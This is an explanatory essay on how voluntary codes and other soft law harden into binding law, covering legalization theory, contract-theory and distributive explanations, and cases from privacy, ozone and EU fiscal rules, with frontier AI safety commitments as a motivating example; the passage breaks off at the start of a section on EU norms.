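# When and Why Soft Law Becomes Hard Law: Theories, Evidence and Frontier AI Codes

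## What soft law is and how it can become binding

Soft law consists of norms, such as codes of practice, pledges and guidelines, that guide conduct but carry no legal sanction of their own. Hard law consists of legally binding rules that a court or agency can apply and enforce. Governments, companies and professional bodies produce a great deal of soft law. Some of it later becomes hard law, but much of it never does. A norm's movement from soft law towards hard law is called hardening.

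*The Highway Code*, the official guide to using the roads in Great Britain, sets out both hard law, in rules that use the word "MUST", and soft law, in rules that use "should". A driver must give way to a pedestrian on a zebra crossing, because legislation requires it. Breaking a "MUST" rule is a criminal offence, which can bring a fine, penalty points or, in the most serious cases, prison. A driver should also give way to a pedestrian waiting to cross at a junction. A driver cannot be prosecuted merely for failing to do so, but a court hearing a case under the Traffic Acts may treat the failure as evidence of liability.

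Scholars disagree about where soft law begins. Gruchalla-Wesierski (1984), in *A Framework for Understanding "Soft Law"*, found two camps among international lawyers. One reserved the term for treaty clauses too vague or too weak to bind anyone in practice. The other, which he joined, also counted instruments with no legal status, such as the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. The legal scholars Gary Marchant and Braden Allenby describe soft law as arrangements that "create substantive expectations that are not directly enforceable", a definition the American Action Forum quotes in *What policymakers need to know about soft law*. On that view, a vague treaty clause is better described as weak hard law. Kalimo and Staal (2014), in *"Softness" in International Instruments*, call the term a misnomer because it covers instruments too different to judge as a group.

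The line between soft and hard law is blurry. *Harder Soft Governance in European Climate and Energy Policy* (Knodt and Schoenefeld, 2020) treats hardness as a scale. A recommendation that governments must take into "utmost account" is harder than one they need only take into "account", and requiring them to explain any departure from a recommendation makes it harder still. Legal theorists commonly measure hardness by obligation, precision and delegation.

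A voluntary code is a written set of commitments that firms adopt although no law requires them to. Industry Canada (1998), a federal government department, counted codes of conduct, guidelines and non-regulatory agreements as voluntary codes, and warned that a code alone may be insufficient where a breach could harm health, safety or the environment. In advertising, the ANA, the trade association of national advertisers in the United States, publishes a voluntary ethics code for marketers and runs a self-regulatory program alongside it. Developers of the most capable AI models have made similar commitments, including the White House voluntary commitments of July 2023, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and individual companies' published safety frameworks. Signing the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 is also voluntary,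 but that code accompanies a binding statute, the AI Act, so it is closer to co-regulation.

In co-regulation, industry and public authorities write or run rules jointly within a legal framework. Workplace safety in Ontario is partly co-regulated. Under the Government of Ontario's *Part III.I*, a guide to the province's safety legislation, the Minister of Labour may approve a code of practice as a way of meeting a legal requirement. The ministry then treats employers who follow the code as having met that requirement. Employers may also comply in other ways, so departing from the code does not by itself break the law. Codes without a legal framework must rely on what Brookings (2016) calls "soft enforcement", in which publicity and the fear of a bad reputation make firms keep their commitments.

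### Four routes to legal force

A voluntary code can acquire legal force in four ways. Lawmakers can replace it with a statute of their own design or copy its content into a statute. Without new legislation, an authority can punish firms for breaking their public promises, and a court can use the code to decide what a careful firm should have done.

Replacement happens when lawmakers conclude that a voluntary arrangement is not enough and write binding rules whose content they choose themselves. The European Union has partly replaced its soft coordination of national economic policies in this way. For years it relied on guidelines, codes of conduct, benchmarking and peer review. In December 2011 it created a binding procedure for correcting economic imbalances, and governments that fail to correct them now risk a financial sanction. Saurugger and Terpan (2019), in *Explaining the transformations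 of law*, still rate this enforcement as quite soft because the member governments, rather than an independent institution, take the final decision. Some campaigners plan for replacement from the start. *Making soft law into hard law*, Mind the Gap's guide for civil society groups, recommends establishing voluntary standards first and then pressing for enforceable laws.

Canada made a voluntary privacy code binding by copying it into a statute. In March 1996 a committee of the country's main standards body published the Canadian Standards Association's *Model Code for the Protection of Personal Information* (1996), ten principles that organizations could choose to adopt. The federal government turned to this industry-developed code when it wrote national privacy rules, according to The Philanthropist, a Canadian journal. Schedule 1 of the Government of Canada's *Personal Information Protection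 and Electronic Documents Act* (2000) sets out the code's principles under the code's own title. The first principle, which was voluntary under the 1996 code, now makes an organization legally responsible for the personal information it controls and requires it to name someone to answer for compliance.

Lawmakers can also make a private standard binding without reprinting its text, by naming it in a statute or regulation and requiring people to comply with it, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. *Introduction to Voluntary Codes and Standards* (Coglianese, 2022) cites the building code of Baltimore County, Maryland, which requires generators to comply with the latest editions of two standards from the National Fire Protection Association, a private body. Read literally, that wording lets a private committee change the county's law by revising a standard. Congress has also used the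 technique. In 1970 it directed the federal workplace safety agency to adopt national consensus standards as binding rules unless doing so would not improve safety or health, and in 2008 it ordered the consumer safety regulator to make specific private toy standards mandatory.

Gruchalla-Wesierski observed that whether a code of conduct lends itself to incorporation into national law may depend on its precision. Legislators can copy "name a responsible person" into a statute more easily than "act responsibly". Copying also leaves better evidence than replacement does. Anyone can compare the text of the Canadian code with the Canadian statute, but a claim that a new statute replaced an old pledge has to rest on what lawmakers said and when.

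A company that advertises its adherence to a code while ignoring it may break consumer protection laws, which in many countries forbid businesses to mislead the public. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices. Industry Canada warned in 1998 that failing to comply with a code can bring "regulatory or civil liability", though it gave no cases. These laws are limited as a way to enforce codes because authorities punish the false statement, not the underlying conduct. A firm that never promised to follow a code faces no penalty under them, and one that did can limit its exposure by rewording or withdrawing the promise.

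Courts reach codes by way of negligence. A judge or jury has to decide how a reasonably careful firm would have behaved, and an industry code offers a ready-made answer. Coglianese collects American examples that differ a good deal in how much weight the code received:

- In 1989 the Supreme Court of Nevada upheld an instruction that told jurors to presume an elevator's manufacturer and owner negligent if the elevator violated an industry safety code and the violation caused the injury.
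- In 1981 a federal appeals court let the maker of a power saw use a private product standard as some evidence of its own due care. The court also approved the exclusion of a federal workplace regulation, reasoning that the regulator might demand more of employers than the industry considered reasonable.
- In 1987 the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania upheld a refusal to admit an engineering standard for electric hoists. The injured person had sued under strict liability, where the manufacturer's care is not in issue, so conformity with the standard was irrelevant.

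Kentucky and Indiana have gone further by statute and presume that a product is not defective if it met the standards of its time, unless the injured person proves otherwise. A code can therefore protect a firm from liability as well as expose it, which gives companies a reason to help write one.

Canadian lawyers describe a similar position. *Voluntary Approaches, the Environment and the Law*, a study of Canadian environmental codes, says a plaintiff can use failure to comply with a relevant code to establish negligence. A code may also affect whether a company owed the plaintiff a duty. When plaintiffs sued the mining company Hudbay over abuses they attributed to its subsidiaries' security personnel, they had to show a sufficiently close relationship with the parent company, which depends partly on expectations and the company's representations. Hudbay had adopted a voluntary code as part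 of its human rights policy, and Mondaq's *Codes of responsible business conduct* treats that adoption as a factor in the case. Where most of an industry follows a code, a court may use it to judge even a firm that never signed it, which would not be possible in a claim based on a broken promise.

In international law, a non-binding principle can become binding without anyone enacting it if states come to accept it widely and treat it as a legal obligation (Chatham House, *Influence of soft law grows in international governance*, 2021). Lawyers call the result customary law.

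### Softening

Binding rules can also soften, either by losing their legal force or by keeping it while the obligation or the enforcement weakens. In *Explaining the Transformations of Law*, an earlier outline of their project, Saurugger and Terpan (2018) distinguish three channels through which norms can harden or soften: treaty revision, legislation and court interpretation.

The European Union's budget limits softened and then hardened within about fifteen years. Under the Stability and Growth Pact of 1997, member states must keep their deficits below 3% of GDP and their debts below 60%. The limits were binding, but a penalty needed a qualified majority of national ministers, who were unlikely to vote to punish one of their own. France and Germany ran excessive deficits in 2002 and 2003 and then succeeded in loosening the criteria, including through a more generous reading of the "severe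 economic downturn" that excuses a breach. From 2010, during the financial crisis, governments tightened the rules. Under the new voting rule, a financial sanction that the European Commission recommends goes ahead unless a qualified majority votes against it. A separate treaty, which 25 of the 27 member states signed in 2012, added supervision by the European Court of Justice.

Some states promote a new soft instrument to weaken a hard one they dislike, according to Kalimo and Staal, who follow the scholars Gregory Shaffer and Mark Pollack. Kalimo and Staal also record a long-standing complaint from campaign groups that voluntary instruments tend to stall negotiations over binding ones.

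### The selection problem

Historians of hardening usually start from a statute and work backwards, and they seldom write about codes that stayed voluntary. They find a voluntary code, then a scandal or crisis, then a law, and the sequence looks like cause and effect.

An invented example shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose 100 industries adopt voluntary codes and 20 of the codes later become law. A researcher studies only those 20, finds that 15 became law after a scandal, and concludes that scandals cause hardening. But suppose 60 of the 80 industries whose codes stayed voluntary also had a scandal. Then codes became law in 15 of the 75 industries with a scandal and 5 of the 25 without one, which is 20% in both groups. The scandals made no difference, but the researcher couldn't have discovered this by studying only the codes that became law.

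Counting statutes also misses threats that worked. If a minister threatens to legislate and firms change their conduct enough to satisfy the minister, no statute follows. The count captures only the threats that failed to move firms and ended in legislation. This is a large gap, because legal threats appear to be one of the things that make codes work. Industry Canada, summarizing a symposium on voluntary codes, listed actual or implied legal threats among the outside conditions that bear on the codes' success, along with market and peer pressure.

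Code-writers often present the absence of a statute as an achievement. The ANA claims that its efforts "stave off regulation at the state and federal levels". The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2024) says in its global marketing code that the code minimizes the need for legislation. They may be right that voluntary action can make a statute less likely, an effect called forestalling. But both organizations have an interest in the claim, and there would also be no statute if no legislature had ever planned to act.

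Academic studies also tend to select cases where change has already happened. Saurugger and Terpan chose three policy areas that had all changed and been through a crisis, and limited their analysis to hardening. With no crisis-free area for comparison, they can show that hardening followed crises in these fields, but not how often crises leave the law unchanged. They also set out to examine the idea that poor compliance with a norm makes hardening more likely. In their own account of the French and German deficits, however, a conspicuous breach led to softer rules. Knodt and Schoenefeld likewise assembled studies of fields where hardening had already emerged, and they acknowledge that earlier theory left the causes of such movement underexplored.

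Three questions help in judging how much weight any piece of evidence deserves. The first is what the researchers compared. A history of a single code can, at best, compare the years before an event with the years after it. A study that compares industries under threat with similar industries that are not under threat can support a stronger conclusion.

Writers on soft law easily conflate three outcomes: a voluntary code, a change in firms' conduct, and a statute. Firms can sign a code without changing their conduct. They can also change their conduct so thoroughly that little case remains for a statute. Whether the threat of legislation succeeded then depends on whether the outcome being measured is firms' conduct or the passage of a statute.

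An experiment may show that a threat changes how participants behave, but it cannot show how often real legislators carry out their threats. A legislative history has the opposite limitation because it can document what lawmakers said they were responding to, but not whether they would have passed the law anyway.

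## Legalization theory: obligation, precision and delegation

In 2000 the journal *International Organization* devoted a special issue to the growing use of law in world politics. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, gave the other contributors a common way to describe how hard or soft an arrangement is. They define legalization as the degree to which an arrangement has three properties:

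- Obligation is how far a rule legally binds the actors it addresses.
- Precision is how unambiguously a rule defines the conduct it requires, allows or forbids.
- Delegation is how far third parties, such as courts and agencies, have authority to interpret, apply and enforce the rule. It can include authority to make further rules.

Each property comes in degrees and can vary without the others. An act of Congress that caps emissions of a pollutant is high on all three, because it binds everyone in the country, sets a clear limit, and gives courts and an agency the authority to apply it. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is binding and quite precise, but the governments that wrote it gave almost no authority to anyone else. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East–West declaration on security and cooperation in Europe, is moderately precise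 but not legally binding.

### Measuring each dimension

A legal obligation differs from a moral or political one in how other parties can respond to a breach. An injured state can bring a legal claim, use legal procedures and demand reparation only if the agreement is binding, though it can complain and apply political pressure either way. Legal obligation also limits how a government accused of breaking a treaty can defend itself. It has to argue from the text and its exceptions, and can't simply plead that its interests have changed.

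Abbott and colleagues rank the signs of obligation from high to low:

1. The commitment is unconditional, and its language shows an intent to be bound. Under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, for example, an embassy's archives are "inviolable at any time and wherever they may be".
2. The treaty is binding in form, but states expect one another to drop it if circumstances change.
3. The commitment has conditions, reservations or an escape clause. Most arms control agreements let a party withdraw if "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests.
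4. The commitment only exhorts. Members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) must "endeavor" to adopt certain economic policies.
5. A body without law-making power issues the norm, or the norm is only a recommendation or guideline. Declarations of the UN General Assembly belong here.
6. The parties expressly deny any intent to be bound. In 1992 governments put the words "Non-Legally Binding" into the title of their principles on forests.

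Most voluntary codes fall in the last two levels of the list. The middle levels show how much lawmakers can weaken a formally binding rule through its wording alone.

The more precise a rule is, the less room it leaves for reasonable interpretation. The most precise rules raise only narrow questions of meaning. Less precise rules raise substantial but limited questions, and rules below those leave broad discretion. Standards such as "do not drive recklessly" are less precise still, and have a definite meaning only in a particular situation. The least precise provisions are so general that nobody can tell whether an actor has complied, such as the requirement in the labor agreement attached to the North American Free Trade Agreement that governments "provide for high labor standards". Precision also requires that the rules in a set not contradict one another.

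Vague wording is less of a problem where a strong court can interpret it. If a legislature bans reckless driving instead of setting a speed limit in advance, judges decide afterwards what counts as reckless, and their decisions gradually define the term. International bodies rarely have that authority, so the governments that a vague norm is supposed to restrain usually interpret it themselves.

Delegation has two scales, one for settling disputes and one for making and implementing rules. The dispute scale starts with courts that issue binding decisions, have general jurisdiction and hear cases from private parties. It descends through courts with limited jurisdiction, binding arbitration, nonbinding arbitration, mediation and organized bargaining to pure political bargaining. The rule-making scale starts with binding regulations and central enforcement. It descends through regulations that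 states can opt out of, binding internal policies, technical standards for coordination, public monitoring, and recommendations with confidential monitoring. General statements of principle and forums for talks are at the bottom.

Even two scales may be too few. Bradley and Kelley (2008), in *The Concept of International Delegation*, distinguish eight kinds of authority that states can give an international body, including adjudication, monitoring, agenda-setting, and research and advice. They add that the extent of a delegation depends on its legal effect and on the body's independence. Greater precision can also reduce delegation, since a detailed rule leaves less for the body to decide. At the 1998 conference that created the International Criminal Court, American negotiators pressed for "clear, precise, and specific definitions of each offense" to avoid a broad delegation.

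### Eight types of arrangement

If each dimension is simply high or low, there are eight possible combinations. Abbott and colleagues arrange them roughly from most to least legalized:

| Type | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | High | High | European Community law; the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property |
| 2 | High | Low | High | The European Economic Community's original competition rules |
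| 3 | High | High | Low | US–Soviet arms control treaties; the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer |
| 4 | Low | High | High (moderate) | Agenda 21, the 1992 UN plan for sustainable development |
| 5 | High | Low | Low | The Vienna Convention on the ozone layer |
| 6 | Low | Low | High (moderate) | The World Bank; UN specialized agencies |
| 7 | Low | High | Low | The Helsinki Final Act; technical standards |
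| 8 | Low | Low | Low | The Group of 7; spheres of influence |

The order depends on how the dimensions are weighted, with obligation counting most, delegation next and precision least. The article offers little explicit argument for putting obligation first beyond calling it "a peculiarly important facet of legalization", but its account of the dimension suggests that obligation matters most because it makes legal claims, procedures and remedies available. Strong delegation also seems to depend on obligation, because states almost never give a court authority over commitments that do not bind them.

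Delegation ranks above precision because a third party with authority can make a vague rule precise. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, broadly forbids conspiracies "in restraint of trade", and American courts have spent decades working out what that covers. European competition law developed in a similar way. Abbott and colleagues therefore regard many binding but vague arrangements with strong courts as virtually equal to fully legalized ones. They rate the Montreal Protocol lower, despite its detail, because nobody outside the parties had significant authority to apply it.

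A simple scoring scheme reproduces the order. If an arrangement earns 4 points for high obligation, 3 for high delegation and 2 for high precision, the eight types score 9, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 0. The points are only illustrative, but they show that the order, oddly, does not give obligation strict priority. Agenda 21, which binds nobody, scores 5 and ranks above the Vienna Convention, a binding treaty that scores 4.

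Abbott and colleagues acknowledge that a strong legal obligation like the Vienna Convention's might be more legalized than a weaker one like Agenda 21's, even though Agenda 21 is more precise and involves more delegation. They add that a precise nonbinding text may be more legalized than a vague one with a modest administrative body. The table works well for separating fully legalized arrangements from barely legalized ones, but it cannot be used to rank similar arrangements in the middle, where many soft instruments fall.

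### What the definition leaves out

The definition covers the features of rules and procedures. It excludes their effects, including whether anyone complies, and it excludes how demanding the rules are.

The 2000 definition of legalization leaves out compliance so that researchers can study it. If hard law meant law that people obey, the claim that people obey hard law more than soft law would be true by definition, and no one could test it. In the same special issue, Ellen Lutz and Kathryn Sikkink compared three areas of human rights in Latin America: torture, disappearance and democratic governance. They found the least compliance on torture, the most legalized area, and the most compliance on democratic governance, the least legalized. Three areas are too few to show that legalization makes no difference, and some rights may be easier for governments to respect, but researchers could not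 have found this result if the definition had included compliance.

The definition of legalization also excludes stringency, for a similar reason. A nonbinding conference declaration can have exactly the same content as a treaty or national statute and differ only in legal status. A more precise rule is not necessarily stricter, either. Suppose a group of drivers normally travel at 50 miles per hour and take "drive slowly" to mean 10 miles per hour less than usual. The vague instruction slows them to 40, while a precise limit of 55 has no effect on them. A legislature can therefore harden a code by making it binding and precise while also weakening its requirements.

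### Hardening on one dimension at a time

The international agreements on the ozone layer show how a regime can harden unevenly. In 1985 governments adopted *The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*. Its central duty is that parties "shall take appropriate measures" to protect human health and the environment from the effects of human activities that modify the ozone layer. The word "shall" makes this a legal duty, but "appropriate" leaves each government to decide how much to do. Abbott and colleagues describe most of the convention's commitments as general or even hortatory, and no independent institution supported them. The convention was therefore high on obligation but low on precision and delegation.

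Two years later governments added the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*. Its preamble refers to the parties' obligation under the convention to take appropriate measures, and the protocol sets out precise and elaborate rules. Governments revised it in London in 1990, Nairobi in 1991 and Copenhagen in 1992. Obligation was high from the start and stayed high, precision rose sharply, and delegation at first remained low.

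Delegation then increased a little as the parties, through practice and later revisions, developed a system for reviewing implementation, with a procedure for dealing with noncompliance. Abbott and colleagues judge that this procedure still falls short of third-party dispute settlement, though it appears to have had some influence on behavior. In *Introduction*, the opening article of the special issue, Goldstein, Kahler and colleagues stress instead that the review system involves third parties. The two descriptions are compatible, but a table that rates delegation only as "high" or "low" cannot show a partial increase.

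Human rights provide a clearer case of a soft norm becoming hard than the ozone agreements, which were never soft law because the convention was binding from the beginning. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 was explicitly aspirational and not very precise, and its institutions were weak. The later International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights imposes binding obligations, spells out concepts that the declaration only sketched, and creates modest implementing bodies. The norms hardened on all three dimensions, though least on delegation.

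The declaration also gained legal force by contributing to customary international law and because several countries wrote it into their constitutions. A researcher who compared only the declaration and the covenant would miss both developments.

In other cases, obligation changes most. Goldstein and colleagues mention voluntary guidelines on hazardous pesticides and chemicals, which two UN bodies issued and governments later turned into binding treaties. Canada did something similar at national level when it wrote the principles of an existing voluntary code into its privacy statute. Obligation can also rise by contract. The World Bank's policies on matters such as environmental assessment and the treatment of indigenous peoples become binding on a borrowing government once the bank writes them into a loan agreement.

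A rule can become more precise without any change to its text. The European Economic Community's founding treaty prohibited agreements that distort competition. The drafters deliberately left this standard open because they could not foresee every kind of misconduct, and European courts and regulators then built a detailed body of law on it. Strong delegation came before precision, the reverse of what happened with ozone.

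### A measure of hardening, not an explanation

The framework can show that a norm has hardened, and on which dimension, but it does not explain why. Abbott and colleagues "take no position" on whether international legalization is increasing or likely to increase. Their method, comparative statics, compares one fixed arrangement with another, and they consider it unsuitable for studying change over time. They call exploring legal dynamics the "logical next step" for the research program.

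The regimes they use as examples did not all become more legalized. The ozone regime did, but the whaling regime stayed at about the same level even as its substance changed, and international monetary rules became less legalized when governments abandoned fixed exchange rates. Goldstein and colleagues add that the rules on armed intervention had become less precise by 1999. They reject the idea that legalization is natural or inevitable and do not regard hard law as superior to soft law.

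Abbott and colleagues suggest two ways nonbinding norms can harden. Over time, a declaration can shape what states do and what they expect of one another, which can lead to customary law or a stronger agreement. A government that has accepted a soft commitment may also find it harder to object to a binding version later, because the principle of good faith weakens its position. Both mechanisms are plausible, but Abbott and colleagues don't indicate how often they operate or why they work for some declarations and not others. Their framework can be used to describe the large rise in the precision of the ozone agreements between 1985 and 1987, but it doesn't explain the timing.

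The special issue asked why governments choose one legal form over another, including the softer ones, but explaining an initial choice is different from explaining a later change. In *Law, Legalization and Politics*, Abbott and Snidal (2012), two of the original five scholars, argued that researchers who rely on a single theoretical approach cannot fully understand how law, legalization and politics interact, "especially over time".

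### Is the concept too narrow?

The best-known criticism of the framework came within a year, when Finnemore and Toope (2001) called its definition "unnecessarily narrow" in *Alternatives to "Legalization"*. They argued that it captures formal treaties, courts and agencies but misses law as a wider social practice, and that "legal bureaucratization" would be a more accurate name.

Customary law is the most obvious omission. States follow customary rules on self-defense alongside the UN Charter, and no treaty contains all of those rules. Finnemore and Toope also cite the human rights talks that Canada and Norway held with China, which had not ratified some of the main human rights treaties. They argue that the talks could not have happened without customary norms.

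They then question whether precision and delegation belong in the definition. Some well-established international law is influential despite being vague. For example, states often settle maritime boundaries on the basis of "equity". Outside Europe, human rights law operates without compulsory courts. Precision may even weaken commitment. Judith Goldstein and Lisa Martin, writing in the special issue, found that more exact trade rules can mobilize protectionist groups because they can better calculate what freer trade will cost them.

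Finnemore and Toope criticize the definition of obligation most harshly. They consider it circular, since it identifies a legal obligation by the legal procedures and arguments that follow from it and never explains what makes actors feel bound. They argue that a sense of obligation comes from legitimacy. People are more likely to feel bound by rules that are general, clear, public, stable, possible to obey and consistent with what officials do, and by rules they helped to make. For voluntary codes, this implies that a norm's history matters as well as its wording. Finnemore and Toope describe soft law as being "in the process of becoming", and they want to connect the legal debate about how it hardens with research on how norms spread between countries.

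The special issue's editors answered with a joke adapted from a line sometimes credited to Mark Twain. They said that proposing new concepts and trying to apply them is admirable, and that telling others what is wrong with theirs is also admirable and much less trouble.

Abbott and colleagues give a more substantial defense in the original article. They present their definition as a working one for empirical research and say they are not trying to settle what law is. They openly assume that states accept international law as a system, and their obligation scale measures only whether states accept a particular rule as legally binding. This makes the charge of circularity less damaging for measurement, though it leaves the source of obligation unexplained. The problem is smaller still in national law, where a court can usually decide whether a rule binds a company.

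Toope later developed the alternative further with Brunnée in *Legitimacy and Legality in International Law*. They argue that legal obligation, both as a concept and in how it operates in practice, distinguishes law from other norms. They keep obligation, one of the three original dimensions, at the center but look for it in what actors do as well as in what they sign.

Finnemore and Toope's most practical point is that the three dimensions may be more useful separately than as a single concept. The problems with the table's middle rows support this point. "More legalized" can mean that a voluntary code became binding, that it became more detailed, or that an outside body gained the power to enforce it. These changes can happen years apart and for different reasons, and a combined score would not show which one occurred.

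## Why governments and firms start with soft law

Obligation, precision and delegation can describe how a norm hardens. Predicting when it will harden also requires a theory of why governments or firms chose soft law. Hardening becomes more likely once any reason they had to avoid binding rules weakens. Few theorists of soft law try to explain timing, so readers have to infer most predictions from those theorists' accounts of the initial choice.

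### Bargaining costs, autonomy and learning

The standard account comes from Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, two of the scholars who defined legalization in 2000. *Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) summarizes their argument that governments weigh the credibility of a binding agreement against its drawbacks. A binding agreement makes promises more credible because breaking it has worse consequences, and a court or committee can settle questions that the negotiators left open. But a binding text takes longer and harder bargaining, limits a government's freedom in sensitive areas, and is difficult to adapt when circumstances change.

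Soft law reduces these costs. It helps most when there are many parties, the facts are uncertain, a national legislature may refuse its approval, or the gains would be uneven. It also lets governments try a rule, learn from it and revise it. Binding law becomes worth these costs when cooperation would bring large benefits and opportunism (enjoying the other parties' restraint while ignoring one's own promise) would do serious damage.

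Soft law should therefore harden when uncertainty falls or when opportunism becomes more harmful. Suppose manufacturers promise to test a new product before selling it, but nobody yet knows which tests work. A statute that requires a particular test might require the wrong one. After a few years of experience, lawmakers can write the statute with much less risk of that mistake. But if one manufacturer skips the tests and undercuts the rest, the others have a reason to want a statute even if the science is still unsettled.

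Abbott and Snidal don't expect every soft norm to harden. They think soft law is sometimes a "way station" to binding law but is often preferable in itself. This is sensible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a code that stays voluntary for decades doesn't count against it unless someone has measured the uncertainty and opportunism involved.

The account also fits governments better than firms. A voluntary code lets a company keep control of its operations and revise its commitments easily, much as soft law does for a state. But states must generally consent to a treaty before it binds them, whereas a legislature can bind companies that object. Whether a national code becomes hard law therefore depends on the drawbacks and uncertainties of binding rules for lawmakers as well as for firms.

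Some private rules have become hard law with industry support. Bankers working through the International Chamber of Commerce wrote down their common practice on letters of credit, in which a bank promises to pay a seller who presents the right documents. Those rules later became part of a United Nations convention and the Uniform Commercial Code, a model for US state commercial law. The legal scholar Janet Levit, whose study Shaffer and Pollack cite, calls this "bottom-up lawmaking". This case fits the learning account well, since the bankers had decades of shared practice before it became law.

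### Four explanations from contract theory

States routinely negotiate a final agreement and then declare it unenforceable, which large companies rarely do. In *International Soft Law*, Guzman and Meyer (2010) try to explain why. They reject the common answer that states are averse to risk. A soft agreement gives more freedom to a government but also to its partners, so the overall risk may not fall. Guzman and Meyer also doubt that difficulties with ratification explain much. Many governments face little legislative check on treaties, and an American president can make some binding agreements without a vote in Congress.

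Guzman and Meyer's simplest explanation is coordination. Sometimes every party will follow a rule once they agree on it, as with the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, in which 27 members harmonize their ship inspections. A nonbinding text is then enough, and lower-ranking officials can often conclude it without a long approval process. The explanation implies that the parties will make the rule binding if they begin to fear that someone will gain by deviating. Guzman and Meyer concede that it offers no general prediction of which form states will choose.

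The second explanation, loss avoidance, is that states choose soft law to limit what they jointly lose when one of them breaks a promise. When a company breaks a contract, a court can order it to pay damages, and the injured party gains what the violator loses. States rarely pay damages. A state that breaks a treaty loses some of its reputation for keeping promises, but the injured state gains nothing from that loss. Retaliation, such as raising tariffs, hurts both sides. A breach therefore leaves the parties worse off as a group, and the loss is larger if the promise was legally binding.

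A treaty is better for governments than a nonbinding pledge when it prevents a breach that the pledge would not. If everyone would keep even a pledge, the choice makes no difference. If a government would break either one, breaking the treaty does more damage. The parties should therefore choose a treaty if the expected gain from the breaches it prevents exceeds the expected extra loss from those it doesn't.

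Suppose, using invented numbers, that compliance is worth 10 to the parties jointly. If a commitment is broken, they lose that 10, plus a further 1 in reputation and retaliation if it was a pledge, or a further 12 if it was a treaty. The parties therefore avoid a loss of 11 each time the treaty prevents a breach, and lose an extra 11 each time it fails to prevent one. The treaty is better only if it would prevent more than half of the breaches that would occur under a pledge.

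On this argument, frequent breaches justify hardening only if the parties expect a binding rule to prevent enough of them. The argument is much weaker within a country, where fines and damages transfer money between parties instead of simply adding to the loss, so it gives little reason for national codes to stay voluntary. Scott and Stephan, in *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, suggest a different drawback that could apply both within and between countries. They cite some evidence from individual contracts that coercive sanctions may crowd out cooperation that people would otherwise have maintained.

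Guzman and Meyer call their third explanation the delegation theory, although it concerns leading states rather than courts or agencies. A government may break a rule to cheat, hoping that others continue to obey it, or break it openly to persuade them to change it. Soft law makes both easier. The theory predicts that states will prefer soft law when they are unsure whether the current rule will suit future conditions, when they doubt that they could renegotiate it, and when one state or a small group could lead the others to a new rule.

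The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member states agree on export controls for nuclear materials, formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear explosion. Its nonbinding guidelines ruled out civilian nuclear trade with India. In 2005 and 2006 the United States negotiated its own deal with India instead of going to the group first, and in December 2006 Congress amended the American law that blocked it. The group yielded in September 2008 and allowed the trade. Soft law should be more likely to harden when conditions settle, formal renegotiation becomes easier, or several states start promoting rival versions of the rule.

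Their last explanation, international common law, refers to nonbinding rulings and standards through which tribunals and international organizations interpret binding rules. States that can't persuade everyone to accept a demanding rule can instead secure a vague one and create a tribunal to interpret it. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that a state may use force in collective self-defense only after an armed attack on its ally. The ruling formally binds only those two countries, but it now shapes what every state understands the law to require. As with European competition law, the rule hardens without a new treaty or statute. However, the states that create such a tribunal give up some control, and an unpopular ruling can drive others to leave.

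### Who gains from a common rule

Shaffer and Pollack argue that theorists worry too much about cheating and too little about who benefits from cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, the game legal scholars use most often, both players want to cooperate but each fears the other will cheat. Monitoring and enforcement solve that problem. But governments also have to choose the terms of cooperation, and each may want the others to adjust to its own standards. Shaffer and Pollack call this distributive conflict.

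Soft and hard law can be alternatives, when governments choose one or the other, or complements, when one builds on the other. They can also be antagonists, when governments use one to weaken the other. Shaffer and Pollack offer five hypotheses about these relationships:

1. When powerful states agree, soft and hard law tend to work as complements, and soft norms can develop into binding ones.
2. When powerful states disagree, each promotes rules in the forum that favors it, and soft and hard law tend to become antagonists.
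3. When powerful states agree at the expense of weaker ones, the weaker states may use other forums to resist, often through soft law.
4. When countries resist putting an agreement into practice, powerful states add new instruments to increase the pressure, and the resisting governments may answer with their own.
5. States that want to counter an existing rule prefer a harder instrument if they are certain of their interests and have enough support. Otherwise they settle for a softer one.

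The rules against bribing foreign officials are an example of agreement between powerful states. The United States led the effort, which began with soft instruments. A binding convention followed in 1997, once EU members came to favor one. Shaffer and Pollack suspect that scholars see soft law as a natural step towards hard law partly because they draw too many of their cases from areas where the United States and the EU agree.

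The dispute over trade in films and other cultural products developed differently. The EU wanted to exempt them from free trade rules, and the United States wanted to open markets. After neither fully succeeded at the World Trade Organization (WTO), European governments adopted a nonbinding declaration on cultural diversity in 2000. UNESCO, the United Nations cultural agency, adopted a global declaration in 2001 and then a convention in 2005, which only the United States and Israel opposed. The norm thus became formally binding despite a serious conflict between powerful states, but its substance hardened very little. The convention requires little more than best efforts from governments, and they can opt out of its nonbinding conciliation procedure.

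Weaker states used soft law to resist the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, which strengthened drug patents. After American drug companies challenged a South African medicines law, the World Health Organization's executive board backed a strategy that put public health first, and South African officials cited it in their defense. A United Nations human rights body endorsed Brazil's AIDS policy in similar circumstances. The companies withdrew their lawsuit, and the United States suspended a WTO complaint against Brazil. Campaign groups also applied heavy pressure, so the effect of the nonbinding texts is hard to isolate. In 2001 WTO members declared that governments should interpret the agreement in a way that supports public health.

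A connection to hard law can also make a soft-law body less useful. Codex, the international food standards body, became more contentious as governments realized that its standards could affect WTO disputes. If members expect a voluntary code to become law, they have reason to bargain over it as if it were already a statute, which uses up much of the time and effort that soft law was supposed to save.

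### Movement in both directions

Saurugger and Terpan place EU norms on a continuum according to how binding they are and how strongly authorities enforce them. They call a move towards hard law "legalization" and a move away from it "de-legalization". They compare economic governance, migration and cybersecurity, and consider four possible causes of legalization: a severe crisis, poor implementation of existing norms, pressure from EU institutions and pressure from large member states.

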